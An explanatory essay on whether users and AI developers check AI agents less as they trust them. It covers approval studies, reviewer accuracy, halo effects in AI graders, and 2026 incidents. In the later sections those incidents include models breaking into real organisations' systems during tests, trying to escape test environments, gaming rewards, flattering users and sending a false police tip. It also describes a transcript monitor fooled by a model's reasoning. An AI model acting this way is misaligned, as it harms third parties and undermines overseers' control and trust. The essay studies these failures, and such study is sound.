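An AI agent carries out tasks by itself, such as editing files and running commands on the user's computer. Anthropic studied how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code, as they gain experience. Experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes from this that oversight changes form rather than disappearing. The Greek Courier's copy of the study, *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), puts interruptions at 5% of turns for new users and 9% for experienced ones. The longest sessions without a stop also grew, to more than forty minutes, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*.

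Some of the extra interruptions may occur because users who have switched off approval requests can no longer stop the agent by refusing a step. Anthropic also notes that Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some people may have been changing a setting they never liked. People who reach hundreds of sessions are also the ones who were happy enough with the agent to keep using it. The figures on user behavior don't include the errors users missed.

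High approval rates are also weak evidence of careless checking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. If 97% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% too. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent showed them before starting work, so they evidently read some things closely, although a user may reject a plan simply because they would prefer another approach.

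To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more earlier requests. An AI model used as an automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

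The fall from 17% to 5% is the closest this evidence comes to measuring how a clean record affects checking, since 50 harmless requests in a row are a kind of clean record. But fatigue could also explain the fall, because testers tired by 50 interruptions would get worse even if the agent had been making mistakes all along. An experiment could separate complacency from fatigue by giving all testers the same number of requests and planting a few obvious mistakes early on for half of them. If complacency is the cause, the testers who saw those mistakes should catch more of the later commands.

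The 13.6% figure is probably too low for people working on their own projects. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where they had nothing to lose if a file was destroyed. Anthropic also used the study to justify making the automated checker the default, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

Two other studies suggest that users approve harmful actions outside Anthropic's tests too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do; some cases involved both. Users who received unclear requests may have been willing to check but unable to tell what they were approving. Because the study looked only at reports of damage, it can't show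 how often automatic approval leads to damage.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote rules in advance about what an agent could do. Of the 140 rules, 114 required the agent to ask permission at the time. These participants' agents took 148 actions that went beyond the task, including 133 that the participants had personally approved. Fatigue doesn't easily explain this, because they saw fewer requests for such actions than people using the other designs and approved a larger share. Perhaps having written a policy made them feel protected.

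The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) gave risk, the importance of the task, time pressure and trust as reasons for varying how closely they watch an agent. An agent's record should directly affect only trust, so a user who checks less in December than in June may be busier rather than more trusting.

### How many errors do reviewers catch?

Reviewers still have many errors to find. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined a software project written entirely by AI and found that 22% to 23% of the AI's responses during development contained at least one inaccuracy. AI models scored the responses, and a human researcher who rechecked 400 of their verdicts agreed with at least 93% in every category. Simple factual statements were right about 94% of the time, while explanations of how something worked or why it had failed were wrong about 10% of the time.

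Experts do better than the testers in Anthropic's study, but not very well. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest. Even when they doubted the AI, they seldom acted on their doubts. They revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing a wrong AI rating and 17% after seeing a correct one.

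Reviewers could check less if they focused on the outputs most likely to be wrong, but they don't seem able to do this unaided. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) did not find that people checked a language model's wrong answers more often than its right ones when they had no sign of its confidence. When shown a measure of the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, participants reported searching the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones.

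Explanations can make people worse at catching an AI system's errors. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) asked people to verify AI-generated answers using the source document, passages retrieved from it, or explanations written by a language model. The passages and the explanations both saved time, but the explanations made people rely more on the answers and notice fewer wrong ones. A plausible explanation presumably adds as much credibility to a wrong answer as to a right one.

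Rare errors are also harder to spot for reasons unrelated to trust. In the labelling experiments in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. In one experiment, they missed more than half when 10% of items were targets. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and it predicts that reviewers will catch a smaller share of an AI's errors as it improves, even if they try just as hard and trust it no more than before.

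### When checking less is sensible

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 pieces of work and 10% of them contain an error. A reviewer checks every piece and catches 95% of the errors. A new version then makes a tenth as many errors, and the reviewer responds by checking only one piece in twenty. The top half of the table shows the result, and the bottom half repeats the calculation for a reviewer who starts out catching 44% of errors, as the experts in *EduPanel* did.

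| | Errors made | Share caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer, old AI | 100 | 95% | 5 |
| Careful reviewer, new AI | 10 | 4.75% | 9.5 |
| Weaker reviewer, old AI | 100 | 44% | 56 |
| Weaker reviewer, new AI | 10 | 2.2% | 9.8 |

After the AI improves, almost twice as many errors get past the careful reviewer, while the number getting past the weaker one falls by more than 80%. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) writes the chance that an output is wrong as *p*(1 − *q*), where *p* is the AI's error rate and *q* is the share of errors the reviewer catches. If *p* falls to a tenth of its original value and *q* to a twentieth, that chance stays the same when *p*(1 − *q*) = (*p*/10)(1 − *q*/20), which gives an original *q* of about 0.90. Under these assumptions, the improvement lets more errors through only if reviewers were originally catching more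 than about 90% of them, and the studies above suggest that most reviewers catch far fewer.

Even the careful reviewer may be right to check less. If each check takes two minutes, cutting 1,000 checks to 50 saves about 32 hours. If an undetected error takes an hour to fix, the additional 4.5 errors take 4.5 hours, so the reviewer still saves about 27 hours overall. But if each error deletes a customer database and takes 100 hours to repair, the additional errors take 450 hours, far more than the 32 saved. The AI's record and the reviewer's behaviour are the same in both cases, but checking less is complacent in the second because the errors take so much longer to fix.

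A long run of small successes can hide this difference, just as a manager who has seen only typical settlements underestimates the cost of a financial adviser's misconduct. Most of an agent's commands are routine, and a user who learns from them that approval is safe may assume the same of a command that can't be undone.

The number of errors that get through also depends on the volume of work, and people tend to give a better AI more to do. If the weaker reviewer's new AI handled six times as much work, about 59 errors would get through, slightly more than before the improvement. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that halves its error rate while AI-assisted development triples the number of applications. The agency then approves 50% more harmful products, even though each decision is more reliable.

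The reviewer's interests may also differ from the employer's. If a reviewer's only reward for checking is £10 for each error found, a thorough check earns £1 on average when one output in ten is wrong. When one in a thousand is wrong, the reward would have to be £1,000 per error for the same check to earn as much. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves more generally that when pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the cost of keeping people attentive grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection. An employer could avoid the problem by planting known errors and paying people to find them, since the employer controls how common those errors are.

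All these calculations assume that the reviewer knows the AI's error rate, which becomes harder to learn as checking declines. An AI looks better than it is when nobody catches its mistakes, as a lightly checked star does. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people supervising a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because they verify too selectively. A few random checks would keep the estimate unbiased with little effort.

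### Does skill at one task earn trust in others?

Most of the errors in these studies were in the task the AI was already doing. In a strict halo effect, good code or fluent writing would make people think better of a system's honesty or safety. No experiment described here tests that directly.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment that bears indirectly on this question. In it, 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. People who thought well of AI in general were less likely to correct wrong suggestions, and so were people for whom a correction took extra effort. But the experiment didn't assign people their opinions of AI, so those who liked it may have differed in other ways, such as having had better results from it.

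People also use performance on one task to judge ability at another. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites earlier evidence that mistakes on easy tasks lower people's view of an AI's accuracy more than mistakes on hard ones. This is a reasonable way to judge a person, because someone who can't add probably can't do calculus, but it works less well for AI systems, which can fail at simple tasks while succeeding at difficult ones. If people reason the same way from success, they will trust a system that solves a hard programming problem to do easier things it may not do reliably, such as leaving unrelated files alone.

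The inference can fail for the dangerous commands that Anthropic worries about. An agent may cause harm because it misunderstands an instruction, goes further than the user wanted, or follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page, which is called prompt injection. Prompt injection may never have come up in the user's own work. If it hasn't, months of good code are strong evidence about the agent's coding but almost no evidence about how it responds to such an attack.

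To test properly for a halo effect, researchers would show all participants the same transcript of an agent at work, including one questionable action, after telling half of them that the agent had excelled at an unrelated task. If that half judged the action more leniently, they would be trusting the agent more than it deserved because of its skill. Researchers could use the same design to test whether polished prose makes people more willing to believe an agent's reports about its own conduct.

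### AI models as graders

Companies and researchers increasingly use language models to grade the work of other models because human graders are slow and expensive. These AI graders also show a halo effect. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) found that they tend to give similar scores for different qualities of a piece of work, even when it is objectively weaker on some of them.

AI graders may be no more prone to the halo effect than human graders. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models grade 2,377 student essays and measured how strongly each model's scores for separate qualities correlated after controlling for essay quality and grader strictness. On one set of English essays, the median correlation was 0.19 for the models, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two trained human graders. On another, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. An earlier comparison, which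 used different essays for the models and the humans, had suggested that the models showed at least as strong a halo effect, and Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved.

In a test of six cheaper models, asking for each quality's score in a separate request, instead of all at once, cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. This is similar to having different supervisors rate an employee's productivity and teamwork. Separate requests probably remove only part of the halo, because the model still reads the whole essay each time and can form a general impression. Some researchers now routinely grade this way. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does so and cites Thorndike's 1920 paper as a reason.

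A famous name can also change the scores. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge 30 short blog posts that the three models had written. The posts carried true author labels, false ones or none. The label "Claude" generally raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, whoever had written the post. Claude chose its own posts as the best 60% of the time when they carried its name, but only 18% of the time when they carried Gemini's. Labels shifted choices of the best post by up to 50 percentage points but ratings of specific qualities by no more than 12, so narrower questions again reduced the bias. The study covered only ten topics and three models, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

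These names combine a model's reputation with the grader's view of itself. To isolate the second, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate sets of story ingredients chosen from a fixed list, which removed any trace of writing style (*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*). Graders that didn't know who had made a selection showed no general preference for their own. That result adjusts for quality and strictness and excludes two models that gave at least 81% of their ratings to just two adjacent scores. Labelling a selection "your own selection" instead of "another language model" raised its score by 0.29 to 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true. Self-regard may therefore explain some of the effect that Saraf's team found, but it can't explain why Gemini marked down posts that carried its own name.

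Neither experiment gave the graders any information about a model's past results, so a better record might have a larger or smaller effect than a name. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) changed only the author's name in a document's filename and found a small, consistent bias toward human authors over AI ones, and often larger biases that depended on the text. Scrambling filenames and other identifying data before grading would remove the author's name, but a grader might still recognize a model from the words it uses most and the rhythm of its sentences.

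## Do AI developers tolerate misbehaviour from their most capable models?

AI developers have released models despite warnings about the models' conduct and kept models in use after serious incidents. They have also withdrawn an update within days and delayed training a new model. Their published decisions don't show whether developers treat more capable models more leniently, because few of those decisions concern similar misbehaviour by weaker models.

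Misaligned behaviour is conduct by an AI system that goes against what its developers or users intended. Known cases range from flattering users to breaking into other companies' computers.

### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

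OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company came to release a sycophantic model update. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before release said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test that measured it. The company launched the update because the trial users liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

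Sycophancy could itself improve the figures, because people often like being agreed with. OpenAI had also started training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks probably made the problem worse. As with Jett's profits at Kidder, misconduct could produce good results, so the results were weak evidence that the model was behaving well.

OpenAI gave too little weight to a vague complaint, which is closer to weak scrutiny than to a light sanction for a known offence. Its failure to test for sycophancy is still hard to defend, because its own Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had deployed a model whose goals differed so much from the ones it wanted. OpenAI did test for some other kinds of misbehaviour, including deception,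 but used those results more to track progress than to block a launch.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, four days after the release began. Stumpf took far longer to act on Carrie Tolstedt at Wells Fargo. However, OpenAI had a working earlier version to restore, an option Wells Fargo didn't have with an executive.

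OpenAI has since promised to treat deception, unreliability and similar problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. Outsiders will find it hard to check whether it keeps that promise, since they may never hear about a launch it blocked.

### What developers did after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, just after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment, Anthropic began searching its records for break-ins by its own models. Defense One's *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (2026) describes the OpenAI escape and the attack that followed on the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

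The models had been taking part in hacking exercises in which they had to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions told them they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

Further cases came out over the following months.

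| Model | What it did | Disclosed in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model | Broke into real systems during hacking exercises | 30 July | Anthropic paused hacking tests, and paused riskier training for several weeks |
| Mythos 5 | Went beyond the limits of a UK government test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations | 4 August | The UK testers stopped allowing internet access as standard |
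| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into real systems in January | 9 September | Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts |
| Several Claude models, including Haiku 4.5 | Misused real websites, some of them run by US government agencies | 9 October | Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations |

The UK figures come from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the government body that ran the test and first reported the incident. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the October cases, which the company considers much less severe than the break-ins. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports the cut in internet access.

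None of the changes in the table took a released model away from its users. On 31 August Anthropic's partners still had access to Mythos 5, and the company was drafting safety practices for them. One argument for leaving models in use is that the break-ins happened during tests with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. Anthropic found that the safeguards on Fable 5, a generally available model, would have blocked all three incidents it disclosed in July. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that partners use Mythos 5 without those safeguards, so the argument is weakest for the model whose conduct worried Anthropic most.

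The January break-in did not become public for about eight months, mostly because nobody had found it. Anthropic admits that its earlier security work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, and that it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In the meantime, it assessed and released a later version of Opus 4.6. In NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, the company describes the model sending unauthorized emails and aggressively acquiring login tokens in a few cases, but judges the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

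Anthropic released Opus 4.6 knowing about some minor misbehaviour but not about something much worse. As with a lightly checked employee, the model's record looked better than its conduct. This was neglect rather than favouritism, because the gap in checking covered a type of test, and a mediocre model taking the same tests would have gone unchecked too.

Some of OpenAI's disclosures were also slow. By 16 October the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In one, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

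Anthropic also published a case involving one of its smaller models, Haiku 4.5, which gave a police department a false tip about a homicide, writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" (IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026)). The internet restriction that followed applied to every model Anthropic evaluates internally. This is some evidence of even treatment, but a false tip is much milder than a break-in, so the two cases don't show how Anthropic would have treated a small model that broke into a company.

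### Two readings that favoured the models

Anthropic at first described the July break-ins as closer to operational failures than to bad conduct. In its written reasoning, the notes a model produces while it works, Claude repeatedly called the internet a simulation. The company concluded that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise.

Anthropic withdrew that conclusion six weeks later in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), saying "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". The reversal was based partly on reruns in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 at chosen points in its transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that it was on the real internet made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When researchers showed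 fresh copies of Mythos 5 single results from the incident without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to interpret the results as coming from a real system.

The reruns also made one encouraging result look less reliable. In July Anthropic had said that the behaviour it most wanted, recognizing a real target and stopping unprompted, appeared only in the most recent of the three incidents. It warned against drawing conclusions from so few cases, as quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*. The model that stopped was the unreleased research model. When researchers restarted it from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again only about 5.5% of the time.

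Both early interpretations were too favourable to the models. The cause could be a halo effect, or a company's interest in a reassuring explanation for its product's behaviour. It could also be haste, as Anthropic says, because it wanted to inform the public quickly. Two errors in the same direction are weak evidence of bias, and Anthropic found both errors and published the corrections itself.

A model's explanation can mislead an automated checker too. Anthropic tested an AI monitor that reviews transcripts after the event, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident. When it could not see Mythos 5's written reasoning, it flagged about 50%. A confident manager similarly swayed the auditors in Joe's experiment. In the research model's case, however, the monitor would probably have caught the incident only because the model had noticed the harm and written about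 it. A reviewer might do best to judge the actions before reading the explanation.

### The more usable version of Mythos 5

Before any of the July disclosures, Anthropic made the decision in these reports that most resembles a manager's choice between results and conduct. It trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included some early exercises designed to teach it to respect limits. Such exercises typically give the model a task that a legitimate obstacle makes impossible, and reward it only for accepting failure. Anthropic left these exercises out of the second version's training and added a penalty for asking unnecessary questions.

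The second version did slightly worse in tests of alignment, meaning how well a model behaves as its developers intend. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it as Mythos 5. The company now says leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably helped make the model unusually misaligned.

This resembles promoting a productive employee with a slightly worse disciplinary record. But the decline in test scores was small and within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs, and the second version still scored about as well as an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic also had weak evidence, which it now doubts, that the exercises made the model lazy. Given what the company knew then, choosing the second version could have been an honest mistake.

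It could also have been motivated reasoning, since people who prefer one version have a reason to dismiss its bad results as noise. One way to tell would be to check whether the company normally counts equally small improvements in alignment as progress. If it does, it was applying a double standard when it treated this decline as chance.

A later experiment shows that exercises like these can improve a model's behaviour. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and finished training it with a larger set of them. It then tested how far this copy and the released Mythos 5 argued their way around evidence or rules that got in the way of their tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. The copy was trained on a broader set of exercises than the rejected first version, so the difference doesn't measure what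 Anthropic lost by choosing the second version.

Anthropic's staff were also sometimes too lenient about training tasks. Automated monitors flag tasks that a model can cheat on, and people then review each warning. Reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic was creating tasks faster than it could check them at the time, so overwork may explain this better than any wish to protect the model.

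### When caution cost the developer something

Several of Anthropic's decisions count against the idea that it tolerates misbehaviour from its most capable models. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was gaming its rewards. For example, the model had responded to a reward for honesty by adding disclaimer after disclaimer. In April the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks it was using. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features.

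Anthropic made these decisions before the July disclosures, so it was not responding to bad publicity from them. Some of the decisions directly concerned its most capable models. A manager indulging a star would be unlikely to discard three days of the star's work because of how it was done.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes further measures that Anthropic and OpenAI took in the summer. They were releasing some models to selected partners first, slowing other releases and pausing some training, though neither company was stopping altogether. Releasing a model only to partners means that the most capable models can face tighter limits than ordinary ones. However, the purpose may be to prevent misuse by people rather than to punish a model's own conduct.

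Anthropic announced the most expensive step on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, chief executive Amodei (2026) said the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He also says no incident prompted the delay, so it wasn't a penalty for anything a model had done.

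The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. Smaller-scale research continues during that time. In the group's response, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls the announcement "a step in the right direction, but not far enough" and argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible.

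The six-week figure matters more for judging whether Anthropic is lenient, because it roughly measures what the company is willing to give up, while the figure of two to three days estimates how much extra time the world gains. Losing six weeks in a close race is a real sacrifice. But the delay shows that Anthropic will hold back a model it hasn't trained yet, which is easier than withdrawing one that customers already rely on.

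### Do more capable models behave better?

If more capable models reliably behaved better, developers would have a good reason to watch them less. Developers publish a report of test results, called a system card, with each major model, and the card for Mythos Preview gave some evidence that more capable models do behave better. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of part of the card, reports that Mythos Preview failed one test of reckless behaviour 0.8% of the time, compared with 25% for the older Opus 4.5. In another test, researchers started each model partway through a task in which it had already begun to act destructively. Mythos Preview continued to act destructively 18% to 25% of the time, compared with 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6.

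The next model, Mythos 5, departed sharply from that trend. It behaved worst of eight Claude models in a simulated version of the hacking exercise. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not indicated that it would misbehave so severely.

The table shows Anthropic's later results for the simulated exercise and for a second test, in which models could finish an ordinary programming task only by probing or breaking out of their test environment. Opus models are larger than Sonnet models, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the most capable of the group.

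| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to get out of the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, attempts to escape the test environment fell with every new version, while harmful actions in the hacking exercise became more common overall. Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape but did something severely harmful in a third of its hacking runs. Sonnet 5, a smaller model, had the best record in the hacking exercise. Anthropic's own figures show that Sonnet 4.6 was more likely to try to escape than Mythos 5, although Anthropic says Mythos 5 was the most likely of all the models.

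The eight models' rankings on the two tests have a correlation of exactly zero. The result is rough with so few models, but good conduct on one test did not predict conduct on the other. Skill at writing software is presumably an even worse predictor of conduct.

The percentages come from simulations in which an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so they don't estimate how often models misbehave in normal use. In every harmful hacking run that Anthropic reviewed, the model's reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way. Newer models have also had newer training, so the improvement in escape attempts may have come from better training rather than greater ability.

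A more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. Two models may be equally willing to attack the wrong company, but only the more skilled one may be able to break in. A developer that allowed both models the same rate of reckless behaviour would therefore accept more risk from the more capable one.

### How a model differs from a star employee

A developer that withdraws its best model or makes it much more cautious risks losing customers to a rival, which gives it a reason to be lenient. Because a model can't resign, the developer doesn't have to fear losing it to a competitor, as Barings feared losing Leeson. The model also can't threaten to leave with the clients, as a star adviser can.

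The developer also depends far more on one model than most firms do on one employee. Many customers and internal teams may build their work around it. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that its first search had picked out. No human team could have read so many, but the reviewer was closely related to the models under review. If the models share a blind spot, such a review may miss the same problems.

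A model's faults can do more harm than a dishonest trader's because a developer may run thousands of copies of the model at once, all with the same faults. In the monitoring that accompanied Mythos Preview, attempts to get around restrictions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses, which could still mean nearly 100 cases in every million. In the employer's formula from earlier, both the extra profit and the expected cost grow with the number of copies, so a model that is worth keeping at a small scale isn't automatically safe to use everywhere.

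Other differences make leniency harder to excuse for an AI developer than for the employer of a uniquely talented trader, because the developer has more alternatives. Wells Fargo had no way to correct Tolstedt's character, but a developer can retrain a model and check whether the change worked. It can also keep the model in use but block certain actions, add a monitor, or limit access to certain users. If it does withdraw the model, the withdrawal need not be permanent, since a new model often arrives within months.

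Developers can also investigate in ways that employers can't. They can put a model back in the same situation, change one fact, and see whether it misbehaves again. Anthropic did something like this with Mythos 5, whereas nobody could return Jett to January 1994 to see whether he would make the false entries again. Anthropic's researchers also examined the numerical activity inside the models, which weakly suggested that their explanations were sometimes more confident than their internal state. These methods are imperfect, but they give developers less excuse than banks have for relying on an offender's own account.

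Punishing one employee may deter others, and letting one off may encourage them, but a model learns from what training rewards, not from seeing another version withdrawn. To better understand the incidents, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks on which models could cheat. In simulations, that model became willing to break out of its test environment and attack other companies' systems. Tolerating cheating in training may therefore spread misconduct more directly than letting one employee off does in a workplace.

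### What would show favouritism

The known incidents mostly involve capable models, partly because breaking into a company takes skill. A reckless model that fails to break in leaves no victim and may never appear in a public report. Comparing how developers treated the models in these incidents would therefore mostly mean comparing capable models with one another. Developers also choose what to publish, and many of their responses, such as pausing tests, apply to every model.

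Release decisions are also hard to interpret because a developer has an ordinary commercial reason to release a better product, just as a firm has a good reason to hire a productive worker. OpenAI would probably not have launched an update that users disliked in testing and that felt slightly off to its experts. This would not show that popularity had made OpenAI more tolerant of sycophancy, because an unpopular update isn't worth launching anyway.

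Choices between two versions of the same model, like the one Anthropic made with Mythos 5, would make a better comparison. Researchers would need a complete list of such choices, including those in which the developer picked the less useful version or released neither. Suppose developers picked the more useful version in 92% of cases when it also behaved better, and in 90% when it behaved worse. Conduct would have had almost no influence on their choices. If developers accepted larger declines in conduct in return for larger gains in usefulness, they would be making the same kind of trade managers make with star performers.

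Such a list still couldn't separate bias from calculation, but a version of the experiments proposed earlier for managers and users could. A developer's safety staff would judge a real incident and estimate how likely the model was to repeat it. Only half of them would see the model's excellent scores in mathematics and programming.

Researchers could check the estimates by running the model a few hundred times in similar simulated situations and counting how often it repeated the offence. They would need to interpret the count carefully, because a model may behave differently when it detects a simulation. But unlike a star employee's record, the count would not depend on how closely anyone had been watching.

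METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, may be able to collect some of the records. Anthropic has agreed to give it wide access to the company's transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks. The agreement covers the break-ins, but to look for favouritism, METR would also need the files on models that Anthropic decided not to release.
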